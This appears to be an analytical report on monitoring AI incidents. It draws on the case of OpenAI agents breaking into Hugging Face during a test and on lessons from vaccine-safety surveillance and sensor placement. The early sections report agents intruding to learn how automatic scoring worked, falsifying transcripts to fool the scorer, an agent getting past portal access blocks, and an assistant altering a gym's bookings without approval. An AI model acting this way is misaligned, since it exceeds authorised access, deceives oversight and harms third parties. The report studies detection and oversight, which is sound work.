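OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so detecting it again is an easy test. The report also gives no false-alarm rate. The new rule for severe alerts may be a more important change. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

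OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

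Hugging Face's logs recorded the commands but could not establish how many agents issued them or why. Its timeline described the intruder as a single agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions. Records from OpenAI, the developer, showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

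### Searching old logs for a newly discovered pattern

Once investigators know what a harm looks like, they can search stored records for earlier cases that nobody recognised at the time. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of stored runs from training and testing. Its timeline now includes a message that one agent left for others on 12 May and a file that agents wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face was connected to the July attack.

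The choice of search term affects which transcripts investigators find. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later text search for the place where the agents left messages returned 1,196. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, so the first search had missed about 1,000 and the second about 100.

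To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of all messages could still be missing from the transcripts, by the rule of three.

This kind of search requires the developer to have kept a record of the agents' actions and, ideally, their reasoning, with an identifier for each agent and a time for each action. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. Most transcripts were also missing small parts.

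The records must also be trustworthy. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious falsifications, but they could have missed subtler ones. A second record that the agent cannot alter, such as the target's own log, would help expose them.

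The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI over six days to read the results, or roughly $300 per transcript if the work on the messages is included. Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations at a tiny fraction of that cost, but many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It is therefore more practical to run a cheap text search and read only the matches closely. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. It made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

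Nobody can search further back than the records go. With a 30-day retention limit, a search on 20 July would have reached back only to 20 June and missed everything from May. Transcripts of internal tests are relatively easy to keep because they need not contain customers' conversations. Keeping records of agents in ordinary use for longer means storing more of what people asked them to do.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026, Citizens and Technology Lab, Cornell University) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This suggests that the evidence already existed but developers had lacked a reason to look for it.

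### A Medicare portal and a gym's waiting list

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page. Australian officials said the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. They knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

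In this case OpenAI notified the Australian government. The AI Incident Database entry does not date the notification, so the detection delay cannot be calculated from it, and it does not mention any earlier alarm at the portal. The entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, but does not make clear whether the agent was in an internal run or serving a customer. The portal had refused the agent several times. A log showing repeated refusals followed by a successful visit to a restricted area would have been a strong warning, even to an operator who had never considered AI agents.

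A smaller case arose from ordinary use, when a user asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system without approval so that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. ABC News reported the case, and the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber security agency, drew attention to the report on 11 August.

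The monitoring that worked at Hugging Face would probably have missed the assistant's changes to the gym's bookings, because there were only a few of them, whereas Hugging Face had thousands of unusual actions to connect. The customer who lost a place might have noticed, but would have had no reason to suspect somebody else's AI assistant. ASD advises users to review and approve what their agents do, especially where other people are involved. This relies on users to detect problems, but they may not know the gym's rules and can approve only the actions the assistant shows them.

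### Identifying the agent and reporting what it did

An agent identifier could help the gym. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a record to each running copy of an agent, listing details such as the tools it may use and any certificates it holds. A related process, identity binding, verifies a person or company and links them to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

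With such identifiers, the gym could tell that an agent had changed the waiting list and ask its developer to investigate. It could also count all bookings by agents, which would give the denominator for an incident rate. But the identifiers are useful only if other organisations recognise them, and Chan and colleagues point out that somebody can strip identifying data from content.

Identifiers would have been less help to Hugging Face because the agents had left the environment OpenAI controlled and were using other people's credentials. Linking the agents' actions to the account owners would have implicated the wrong people. A visitor without an identifier is also not necessarily human.

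Chan and colleagues also want systems through which people or other agents can report incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the companies connected their investigations through matching credentials, a server name and an account, which suggests that reports should include such details. None of these appeared in the public disclosure of 16 July. If Hugging Face had sent them privately to the large AI developers, each developer could have searched its own logs for them. Hugging Face would first have had to find the details, and would have needed a secure way to share them with companies that might include the intruder's developer.

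Attribution is urgent because people may guess wrong about who was responsible. Schneier on Security argues that the same attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. For at least four days, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that the attacker was such a model.

### Watching tools and setting decoys

Another place to monitor is the software that gives agents their abilities, such as tools for browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded tools were designed for environments with few constraints, and most of these tools could take actions. They cite a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,000 tools as evidence that many support finance and business.

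A count of tools can show what agents could do and where harm might appear, but not what they did. It is also a poor denominator for a rate of harm, because one person may download a tool and never use it while another runs it thousands of times a day.

Decoy servers can detect some harmful activity directly. A decoy looks like a real system but has no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to enter it deserves attention. Decoys avoid much of the difficulty OpenAI had with its June alert, where suspicious activity was part of the test. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research environment.

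A decoy can record only the agents that find it. The agents in July were looking for material they expected Hugging Face to hold, so a decoy at an unrelated organisation would probably have recorded nothing. The decoy's operator must also work out whether a visitor is an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person. Even with a reliable count of agents at the decoy, the operator would not know how many had entered real systems.

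### When there is no developer log

OpenAI could identify its agents because it ran them itself and kept their transcripts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record of copies that others run on private hardware. If the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems had used such a copy, identifying them from transcripts would have depended on whoever was running it, possibly the attacker.

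Smaller models also pose this risk. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. Running a model locally also helps defenders keep data private. When Hugging Face analysed the attack with its own copy of GLM-5.2, the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

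Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy agents, rather than depend on the model's developer. They add that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. The falsified transcripts partly support this, although those agents were trying to fool a scoring program. They also want common standards for reports, easier ways to submit them and clear records of conflicts of interest, since some companies have reasons not to report.

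The July case supports the argument that targets should be able to report independently, since Hugging Face disclosed the incident before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. But Hugging Face had a security team, automated monitoring and the computing power to analyse thousands of actions. A gym has none of these, so its report might contain only a time, an account and a description of what changed. A single report like this would look like a booking dispute. If many gyms sent similar reports to the same place, somebody could check whether their customers had used the same assistant.

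## Vaccine safety monitoring and its use for AI incidents

Public health agencies have long pooled reports that mean little on their own. In late 1998, American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999, enough people had reported intussusception, a rare but serious obstruction of the bowel, to suggest a problem. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) says later studies found that the risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination was more than 20 times that in unvaccinated infants. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the American market.

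The reports had gone to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA run together. VAERS is a passive surveillance system, which CDC says relies on doctors, patients and parents to recognise an unusual event and choose to report it. That worked for RotaShield because a bowel obstruction in a recently vaccinated baby is striking. But VAERS doesn't record how many people were vaccinated and has no comparison group, so it can rarely establish whether a vaccine caused an event, and it is poorly suited to detecting a modest rise in a common condition.

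### Checking a known population every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink avoids these problems by monitoring a known population. The CDC set it up in 1990 with four American health plans, and it later grew to ten plans with more than nine million members. Each plan records its members' vaccinations and diagnoses and links them through a study number, so researchers can count illnesses after a vaccine even if no one suspects a connection.

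Since 2005, researchers have checked new vaccines almost in real time. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes the process for a meningococcal vaccine. Every week, eight health plans updated their counts of vaccinations and of selected diagnoses within 42 days after vaccination, grouped by age, sex and health plan. The team chose the diagnoses beforehand. The main outcomes had to be serious, clearly defined, biologically plausible and already reported through passive surveillance.

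Because of the last criterion, the weekly checks test suspicions usually raised elsewhere, just as a search of chatbot logs for bromide could have begun only after a hospital's report.

The clearest success involved a single vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). The Datalink's records of it begin in early 2006. Pediatric News (2008) reports that in the week of 11 February 2007, after 25,779 doses, the count reached 59 seizures within 42 days of vaccination, compared with an expected 38. The excess was large enough to produce a signal, a statistical warning that calls for investigation.

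*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* compared 83,107 children who had the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had received the same protection in two injections on one day. The seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination, and in those four days the combined vaccine roughly doubled the risk (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). It caused an estimated 4.3 extra febrile seizures (seizures brought on by fever) per 10,000 doses, or one per 2,300. A review of the medical records behind the diagnostic codes confirmed 94% of the events as acute seizures.

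A paediatrician who vaccinated 500 toddlers a year would have seen about one extra seizure every five years, too few for any individual doctor to notice among the seizures that occur anyway.

The signal came about a year after the first doses in the Datalink. The government's vaccine advisers dropped their stated preference for the combined vaccine another year later, on 27 February 2008, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2008). The second year included checking that the signal was real. There was also less urgency because the vaccine was already out of use when the advisers met.

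Active surveillance isn't always faster than passive reporting. When Lieu and colleagues applied the weekly test to historical records of RotaShield, it gave a signal in May 1999, in the 16th week, at about the time people were beginning to recognise the problem from voluntary reports. For a rare and dramatic harm, passive reports from a whole country can reveal the problem about as quickly as careful counting in a small part of it.

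The absence of a signal can also be weak evidence that a vaccine is safe. In 2005, VAERS received reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, after the meningococcal vaccine. Davis describes the lack of a signal in the Datalink as timely reassurance for federal agencies. But Lieu and colleagues had expected only 0.18 cases after nearly 120,000 doses. Even if the vaccine had increased the risk fivefold, the expected number would have been 0.9, with about a 41% chance (e^−0.9) of seeing no cases.

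Signals also take work to investigate. Davis reports that one of ten signals over three years led to a change in national policy, while the other nine had other explanations, such as data errors or changes in how doctors coded diagnoses. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed that experience and concluded that some false signals were preventable but others are unavoidable in any active system.

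### Sentinel sites and Sentinel

A country without linked records for millions of people can use sentinel sites. For influenza, a health agency may ask selected clinics to report each week how many patients they saw and how many had flu-like symptoms. The agency can then calculate, at modest cost, the share of patients with symptoms. Because these patients may differ from the wider population, the figures are better for detecting a rise in flu than for estimating how many people in the country have it.

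In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a coordinating centre writes a program that counts the relevant vaccinations and diagnoses, and sends it to each health plan. The plan runs the program behind its own firewall, keeps the identifiable records, and returns only the minimum data required, such as the number of vaccinated one-year-old girls who had a seizure. Davis says the FDA's Sentinel system, which isn't a set of sentinel clinics despite its name, adopted the Datalink's overall model to monitor drug safety for a combined population of more than 130 million people.

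This arrangement would suit AI companies and hospitals that won't pool their records, but the data they need to match is split between them. A health plan holds both the vaccination and the later diagnosis, so it can match them before it answers a query. With a chatbot, the developer holds the conversation and a hospital holds the diagnosis, so if each returned only a total from its own records, nobody would know whether the two totals included the same people.

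### A test that allows for weekly checks

Testing accumulating data every week raises the chance of a false alarm. If a vaccine is harmless and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, 52 weekly tests on separate data would have a 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, chance of producing at least one. Surveillance tests reuse earlier data, so their errors overlap and the true figure is lower. Still, ten evenly spaced tests of accumulating, normally distributed data would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

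The Datalink uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which accounts for the repeated checks. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) describes the version for rare events whose counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Let c be the number of events observed so far and m the number expected if the vaccine is harmless.

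1. If the vaccine is harmless, the probability of observing c events is e^(−m) × m^c / c!.
2. If it multiplies the risk by R, the expected number is Rm, and the probability is e^(−Rm) × (Rm)^c / c!.
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives e^((1 − R)m) × R^c. This likelihood ratio measures how much better the data fit a risk of R than no extra risk.
4. The logarithm of the ratio is (1 − R)m + c·ln(R). It is largest when its derivative with respect to R, −m + c/R, is zero, and therefore when R = c/m.
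5. Substituting c/m for R gives the test statistic:

LLR = m − c + c·ln(c/m)

If c is no greater than m, the statistic is set to zero, because the test looks only for increased risk.

With 4 events expected and 10 observed, LLR = 4 − 10 + 10 × ln(2.5), or about 3.16. The data are about 24 times (e^3.16) as probable if the relative risk is 2.5 as they are if there is no extra risk. This result would be highly significant in a one-off test, since the chance of 10 or more events when 4 are expected is only 0.8%.

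The sequential test requires stronger evidence. Its threshold depends on how long the researchers plan to continue, measured by the number of events expected in that time if the vaccine were harmless. For a limit of four expected events, Kulldorff and Silva give a threshold of 3.245, so ten events would not quite reach it. An eleventh would raise the statistic to 4.13 and produce a signal.

The published thresholds are calculated exactly, but *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) describes a simulation that shows the reasoning behind them. A computer generates, say, a million histories of a harmless vaccine, calculates the statistic at every check and keeps the highest value from each history. The threshold is the lowest value that no more than 5% of these maxima exceed. A harmless vaccine therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding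 the threshold during the whole period of surveillance, however many of the planned checks the researchers make.

The rules must be fixed before the data arrive. If the researchers had required at least two events before any signal, the threshold in the example would have been 2.937, and ten events would have exceeded it. Ruling out alarms based on a single early case allows a lower threshold later, which often speeds up detection. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, monitored up to a limit of 20 expected events, a three-event minimum raises the chance of a signal from 92.1% to 93.6%. The signal also comes slightly earlier on average, at 6.6 expected events instead of 7.0.

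In the seizure example, observing 59 events when 38 were expected gives a statistic of about 4.96. That exceeds even the 4.32 threshold for a limit of 1,000 expected events.

An older version of the test required researchers to choose one value of R in advance. Suppose they expect 100 events and observe 120. The log-likelihood ratio is 1.9 if they chose a relative risk of 1.2, which favours extra risk, but −16.8 if they chose 2, which strongly favours no extra risk. Davis recalls that his team got such contradictory results with a real vaccine, and Kulldorff developed MaxSPRT in response.

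Adjusting the alert threshold cannot correct a wrong expected count. In an early trial of the Datalink system, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the older one, although earlier studies suggested the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at collecting data, so recorded seizures rose over time. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine showed a lower risk. Reports of AI incidents are at least as likely to rise for reasons like better data collection.

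### How the public databases collect AI incidents

The two best-known collections of AI incidents are forms of passive surveillance that rely on reports from journalists rather than doctors. The AI Incident Database is crowdsourced and groups press reports about the same event into one incident. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also aggregates news reports. It includes hazards (potential dangers) as well as actual harms.

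Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both sources for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, the count of American cases rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

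The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When the researchers used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry described, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these estimated harms came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on its users and the other about harmful chatbot characters. Depending on the counting method, the number of cases tripled, rose sixfold or grew several thousandfold.

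Newspapers can still run headlines based on weak incident counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline that reported deepfake fraud on "an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study.

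### Six phases of an AI harm

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful way to make such declarations. It defines six phases for a type of AI harm, borrowing from epidemiology the idea that officials can sometimes identify the stage of an outbreak without knowing exactly how many people are ill.

| Phase | Pattern relative to the amount of use |
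|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, though some may have gone unreported |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less damage |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

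The researchers first tried to assign phases statistically. They designed a procedure that estimates when incidents happened, since reports can arrive months late, and then adjusts for usage and media attention. Other algorithms search for sudden shifts in the resulting series, and a set of rules assigns a phase based on the series' level and trend.

Driverless cars allowed them to check the results. California requires companies that test such cars to report collisions within ten days and to report the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month twice, once from incidents in the AI Incident Database and once from California's collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

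κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.

The result weakens the case for using the database automatically, but the test was harsh. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%. The two series also cover different events. California's includes minor collisions that no newspaper would report, and the database's includes events in other states and events involving Tesla cars under human supervision.

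Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports without using the California figures. They set aside the Tesla cases and the few from small trials outside California, and looked for changes in how companies were using the cars. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise, which showed in a June 2022 incident, and Cruise's departure after an incident in October 2023. Cruise's arrival and departure roughly mark the start and end of the period of greatest risk in the California data, and the statistical analysis of the database had missed both boundaries.

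In a conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues present this as evidence that expert reading finds what the statistics miss. The demonstration is promising, but they already knew the industry's history and appear to have been the only readers. A fairer test would give the incident reports to experts who had not seen the California data and compare their independent answers. They also acknowledge that the changes they found were in deployment, not in how dangerous each car was. Incidents per million miles fell, but the trend was far from statistically significant (p = 0.27).

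Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's reports. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use by counting the GitHub stars for eight deepfake projects, giving older stars less weight. They then adjusted the incident counts for this estimate and for Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and its average stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

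This result held under many changes to the settings, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but the estimate of use could still be wrong. GitHub stars measure programmers' interest and don't count people who make fakes with commercial apps. If people moved from the open projects to such apps, incidents would rise relative to stars even if each fake were no more likely to do harm.

Choosing the phase also required judgement. Under the full six-phase rules, the years after March 2022 were endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues called them endemic and unmitigated instead, because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk overall. Their reasoning is defensible, but a regulator would respond very differently to the two labels, and the data did not establish which was correct.

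### Estimating harm and use separately

The companion framework by Mengesha and colleagues requires less information, only whether harm and use each rose or fell between two periods. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates the amount of exposure and the harm per exposure.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
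|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence doesn't show the direction of either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable". In the worked example, the exposures are conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

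Mengesha and colleagues estimate that exposures rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure fell from 60% to 33%, so they classify the trend as mitigating. After allowing for rough margins of error, they give that classification a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

The separation is useful because a reader who saw only the second pair of totals would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. However, the two estimates are less separate than they appear, because no source counts harmful conversations directly. The researchers multiplied their estimate of exposures by the share of bad replies that OpenAI had published for successive models, measured on conversations chosen to be difficult. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's own tests,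 applied to every company's chatbot, and is weak evidence about what happened in ordinary conversations.

The framework also compares whole periods, so it can miss a harm that rises and falls within one. For example, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days in April 2025, so it would hardly affect an annual comparison.

### Which denominator?

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) makes the strongest public case for better denominators, calling their absence the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting or detecting more failures, or use may have doubled. The agreement among Santoro, the six-phase study and the companion framework is not independent support, because Santoro advises the project behind the study, and the study and framework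 share three authors.

He regards driverless cars as the one area of AI where the problem largely does not exist, since regulators can count crashes and miles. That is true of crashes in general, but calculating the rate of illegal school bus passes required the number of encounters with stopped buses, which could not be worked out from miles driven.

In medicine, the difficulty is choosing what to count. Santoro describes three options. The first is every output of a model, including those no doctor sees. The second is every decision in which a doctor responded to the model, which hospitals could count if their records marked such decisions. The third is every patient encounter in which an AI system was active, which is easy to estimate but doesn't distinguish encounters where the system's role was trivial from those where it was central.

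Suppose a hospital has 10 injuries in 1,000 such encounters, during which its model produced 100,000 outputs and doctors responded to 2,000 of them. The injury rate is 1% of encounters, 0.5% of decisions or 0.01% of outputs. A vendor would prefer to report the rate per output because it is the lowest, while a patient's lawyer would prefer the rate per encounter. Whichever rate is used, showing that the model caused the injuries requires a comparison with patients treated without it, as Santoro points out.

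He also wants the rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group. That is right in principle, but it makes the shortage of cases worse. Ten injuries spread across 20 groups would leave most groups with one or none.

### How far the vaccine model fits AI

Large AI companies have better exposure records than any vaccine programme. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in the estimates cited earlier, compared with the Datalink's nine million members, and its servers can log the time and model version of every conversation. OpenAI could produce weekly exposure counts with little extra work.

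AI models change much more often than vaccines. Children who received the combined vaccine in 2006 and 2007 got much the same product, so the researchers could pool their cases. A developer may change a model several times a year. If each version is counted separately, few cases accumulate before the next change. Combining versions gives larger numbers but could hide the harm from a single version.

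A vaccination also has a date, so researchers can look for harm within a set period after it. But people use chatbots repeatedly, sometimes for years, and a harm may build up gradually. Lieu and colleagues warn that their method is best suited to clearly defined conditions that begin suddenly. For chatbots, it would be easier to apply to an overdose after bad advice than to a gradual loss of friends.

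Doctors don't yet agree on what counts as an AI-related illness. The Datalink could find seizures by searching for existing diagnostic codes, and medical records nearly always confirmed the diagnosis. Hospitals can record psychosis or self-harm, but the diagnosis doesn't show whether a chatbot contributed, so analysts may count a case and later remove it. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adjusts the test's thresholds for such removals, but doctors would still need to agree on a definition.

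The hardest condition to meet is linking use and outcome for the same person, because developers have the usage records and hospitals have the health records. Deliberate misuse adds another difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't declare their activity and that failed attacks go unreported.

### A sentinel group of chatbot users

A group of volunteers could provide this link on a small scale. Suppose a health plan recruits 5,000 adults who use a particular chatbot and were recently treated for psychosis or a suicidal crisis. With their consent, the developer tells an independent research centre which model version each person used each week, and the health plan tells the centre when any of them needed emergency care for another crisis. The centre doesn't need their conversations, and it publishes only weekly totals.

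If 4% of these patients would normally have such a crisis in a year, the centre would expect 200 cases a year, or 3.85 a week. To expect as many cases among adults in general, at an assumed rate of 0.15% a year, it would need to follow about 133,000 people. Harm from a model that encourages delusions is also most likely to appear in the smaller group. If a new version doubled the risk for only 5% of ordinary users, the rate among all of them would rise by 5%, which the test would be very unlikely to detect.

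When the developer releases a new version, the centre starts a sequential test with a limit of 50 expected crises, or 13 weeks. It requires at least three events before a signal, which gives a threshold of 3.54. Here is how an invented run might look:

| Weeks since release | Expected crises | Observed crises | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 30 | 2.6 |
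| 6 | 23.1 | 38 | 4.0, a signal |

According to Kulldorff and Silva's tables, if the new version increased the risk by half, the centre would have an 83% chance of detecting the increase, after about five weeks on average. If the risk doubled, the centre would almost certainly detect it, in about two weeks on average. With a group of 20,000, detection would take about a quarter as long. These times exclude delays in the records, and Lieu and colleagues found that some hospital claims took months to arrive.

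The centre would need to set the expected count carefully, because people who have just had a crisis are at high risk, and their risk usually falls as they recover. If it based this count on their first weeks after treatment, it would expect too many crises later and could miss a harmful update. It should instead compare people at the same stage of recovery, count only each person's first new crisis and allow for seasonal changes.

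After a signal, the centre would check whether the crises were real and whether they followed use of the new version. A holdback group of users kept on the old version would provide the best comparison, since an unrelated event, such as the closure of a local clinic, could also cause a rise in crises. The developer might need to restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while the investigation continued, because waiting a year for certainty would be pointless if the model had changed again by then.

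A faster design would use only the developer's logs. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a random group of 100,000 would include about 150 such users each week. A 50% rise would be obvious almost immediately. But many of these users would be the same people from week to week, which violates the test's assumption of independent events. A rise could also mean people had become more willing to confide in the chatbot. The hospital records are slower, but they would help distinguish an increase in harm from a greater willingness to disclose.

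Volunteers may be more cautious than other patients, and knowing researchers are watching could change how they use the chatbot. The results would therefore be more useful for comparing one version with the next than for estimating national rates. The centre would also need steady funding and independence from the developer. Davis credits the Datalink's success partly to ten-year funding cycles and to investigators who could publish findings without outside pressure.

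## Choosing sensor sites: experiments in water networks and among students

Money spent on a sentinel group of patients can't also pay for a complaint desk or for keeping server logs longer. Engineers who protect water supplies face the same kind of choice, because contamination could pass through thousands of pipe junctions and a city can afford sensors at only a few. The method computer scientists developed for this problem works for any set of sensors, provided someone can estimate what each would detect and how much their detections overlap.

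### The problem and the greedy rule

Leskovec, Krause and colleagues (2007), in *Cost-effective outbreak detection in networks*, start from a list of possible sites, each with a cost, and a list of scenarios, which are ways in which harm could unfold. Each scenario i has a probability P(i) and a penalty that grows the longer it goes undetected. For a chosen set of sites A, the reward is

R(A) = sum over all i of P(i) × (penalty if nobody ever detects i − penalty when the first sensor in A detects it)

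The task is to find the set of sensor sites with the highest reward within the budget. For AI systems, it makes sense to count the delay until somebody acts, not just until a sensor records the harm. Austin's bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations for weeks before anyone at the school district noticed a pattern.

This reward has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. If A is part of a larger set B, then adding a new site s to A gains at least as much as adding it to B:

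R(A with s) − R(A) ≥ R(B with s) − R(B)

A new sensor helps in a scenario only if it detects the problem sooner than every sensor already in place, so the more sensors there are, the less room there is for improvement.

Trying every combination to find the best set is impractical, because there are more than 10^63 ways to choose 20 sites from 12,527, the number of junctions in one of the networks that Leskovec and colleagues studied. The greedy rule picks the site with the largest gain, then the site that adds most to the first, and so on. When all sites cost the same, the set it picks earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward.

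Suppose the budget allows k sites and the best set of k has reward OPT. At any stage, adding that whole set to the sites already chosen would close the gap to OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from its k sites add up to at least the gap, so one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy rule picks a site at least that good, so each choice leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, which never exceeds OPT/e, or about 37% of OPT.

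When costs differ, picking the site with the largest gain per dollar can fail badly. Suppose the budget is $100,000, a $1,000 sensor catches two scenarios and a $100,000 sensor catches 100 others. A planner following this rule buys the cheaper sensor first because it has the better ratio, then can't afford the other, and so catches two scenarios instead of 100.

Leskovec and colleagues therefore run the greedy rule twice, once choosing sites by gain alone and once by gain per dollar, and keep the better result. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible reward. Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, describes a slower procedure that restores the 63% guarantee. It tries every affordable starting set of up to three sites, extends each one using the greedy rule with gain per dollar, and keeps the best result.

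### Contaminated water and spreading stories

Leskovec and colleagues tested the method on a computer model of a city's water network. Contamination could enter at any of the 12,527 junctions in any five-minute interval of a day, which gives about 3.6 million scenarios. Their three objectives were to detect as many scenarios as possible, to detect them quickly, and to limit the number of people who drink contaminated water before detection.

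They then applied the same mathematics to about 45,000 blogs from 2006. Here a scenario was a story that spread as blogs linked to one another's posts, and a sensor was a blog that somebody reads. A good set of blogs let the reader find each story before most other blogs had picked it up.

For comparison, they used simple rules, such as choosing the junctions with the greatest flow or the blogs with the most posts or links. These did much worse, and Leskovec (2009) concluded in his lecture slides on the study that one has to consider how the outbreak spreads. Busy sites work poorly as a set because they tend to detect the same things. For example, two junctions on one large main will record much the same contamination, as two popular political blogs will cover the same stories.

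The greedy rule can be slow because it recalculates every site's gain after each choice. Leskovec and colleagues found a faster method, called CELF. A site's gain never rises as sensors are added, so an old calculation is an upper limit on its current gain. CELF keeps the sites in order of their last known gains and recalculates only the top one. If that site still leads, CELF chooses it without updating the rest. Leskovec's slides describe CELF as an order of magnitude faster than the ordinary greedy rule, and the 2007 paper reports that it was 700 times faster in one comparison.

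Diminishing returns also let planners estimate how far any finished plan is from the best one. No set of k sites can beat the plan's reward by more than the sum of the k largest gains still available. According to Leskovec, this bound gives a much better estimate than the general 63% guarantee does.

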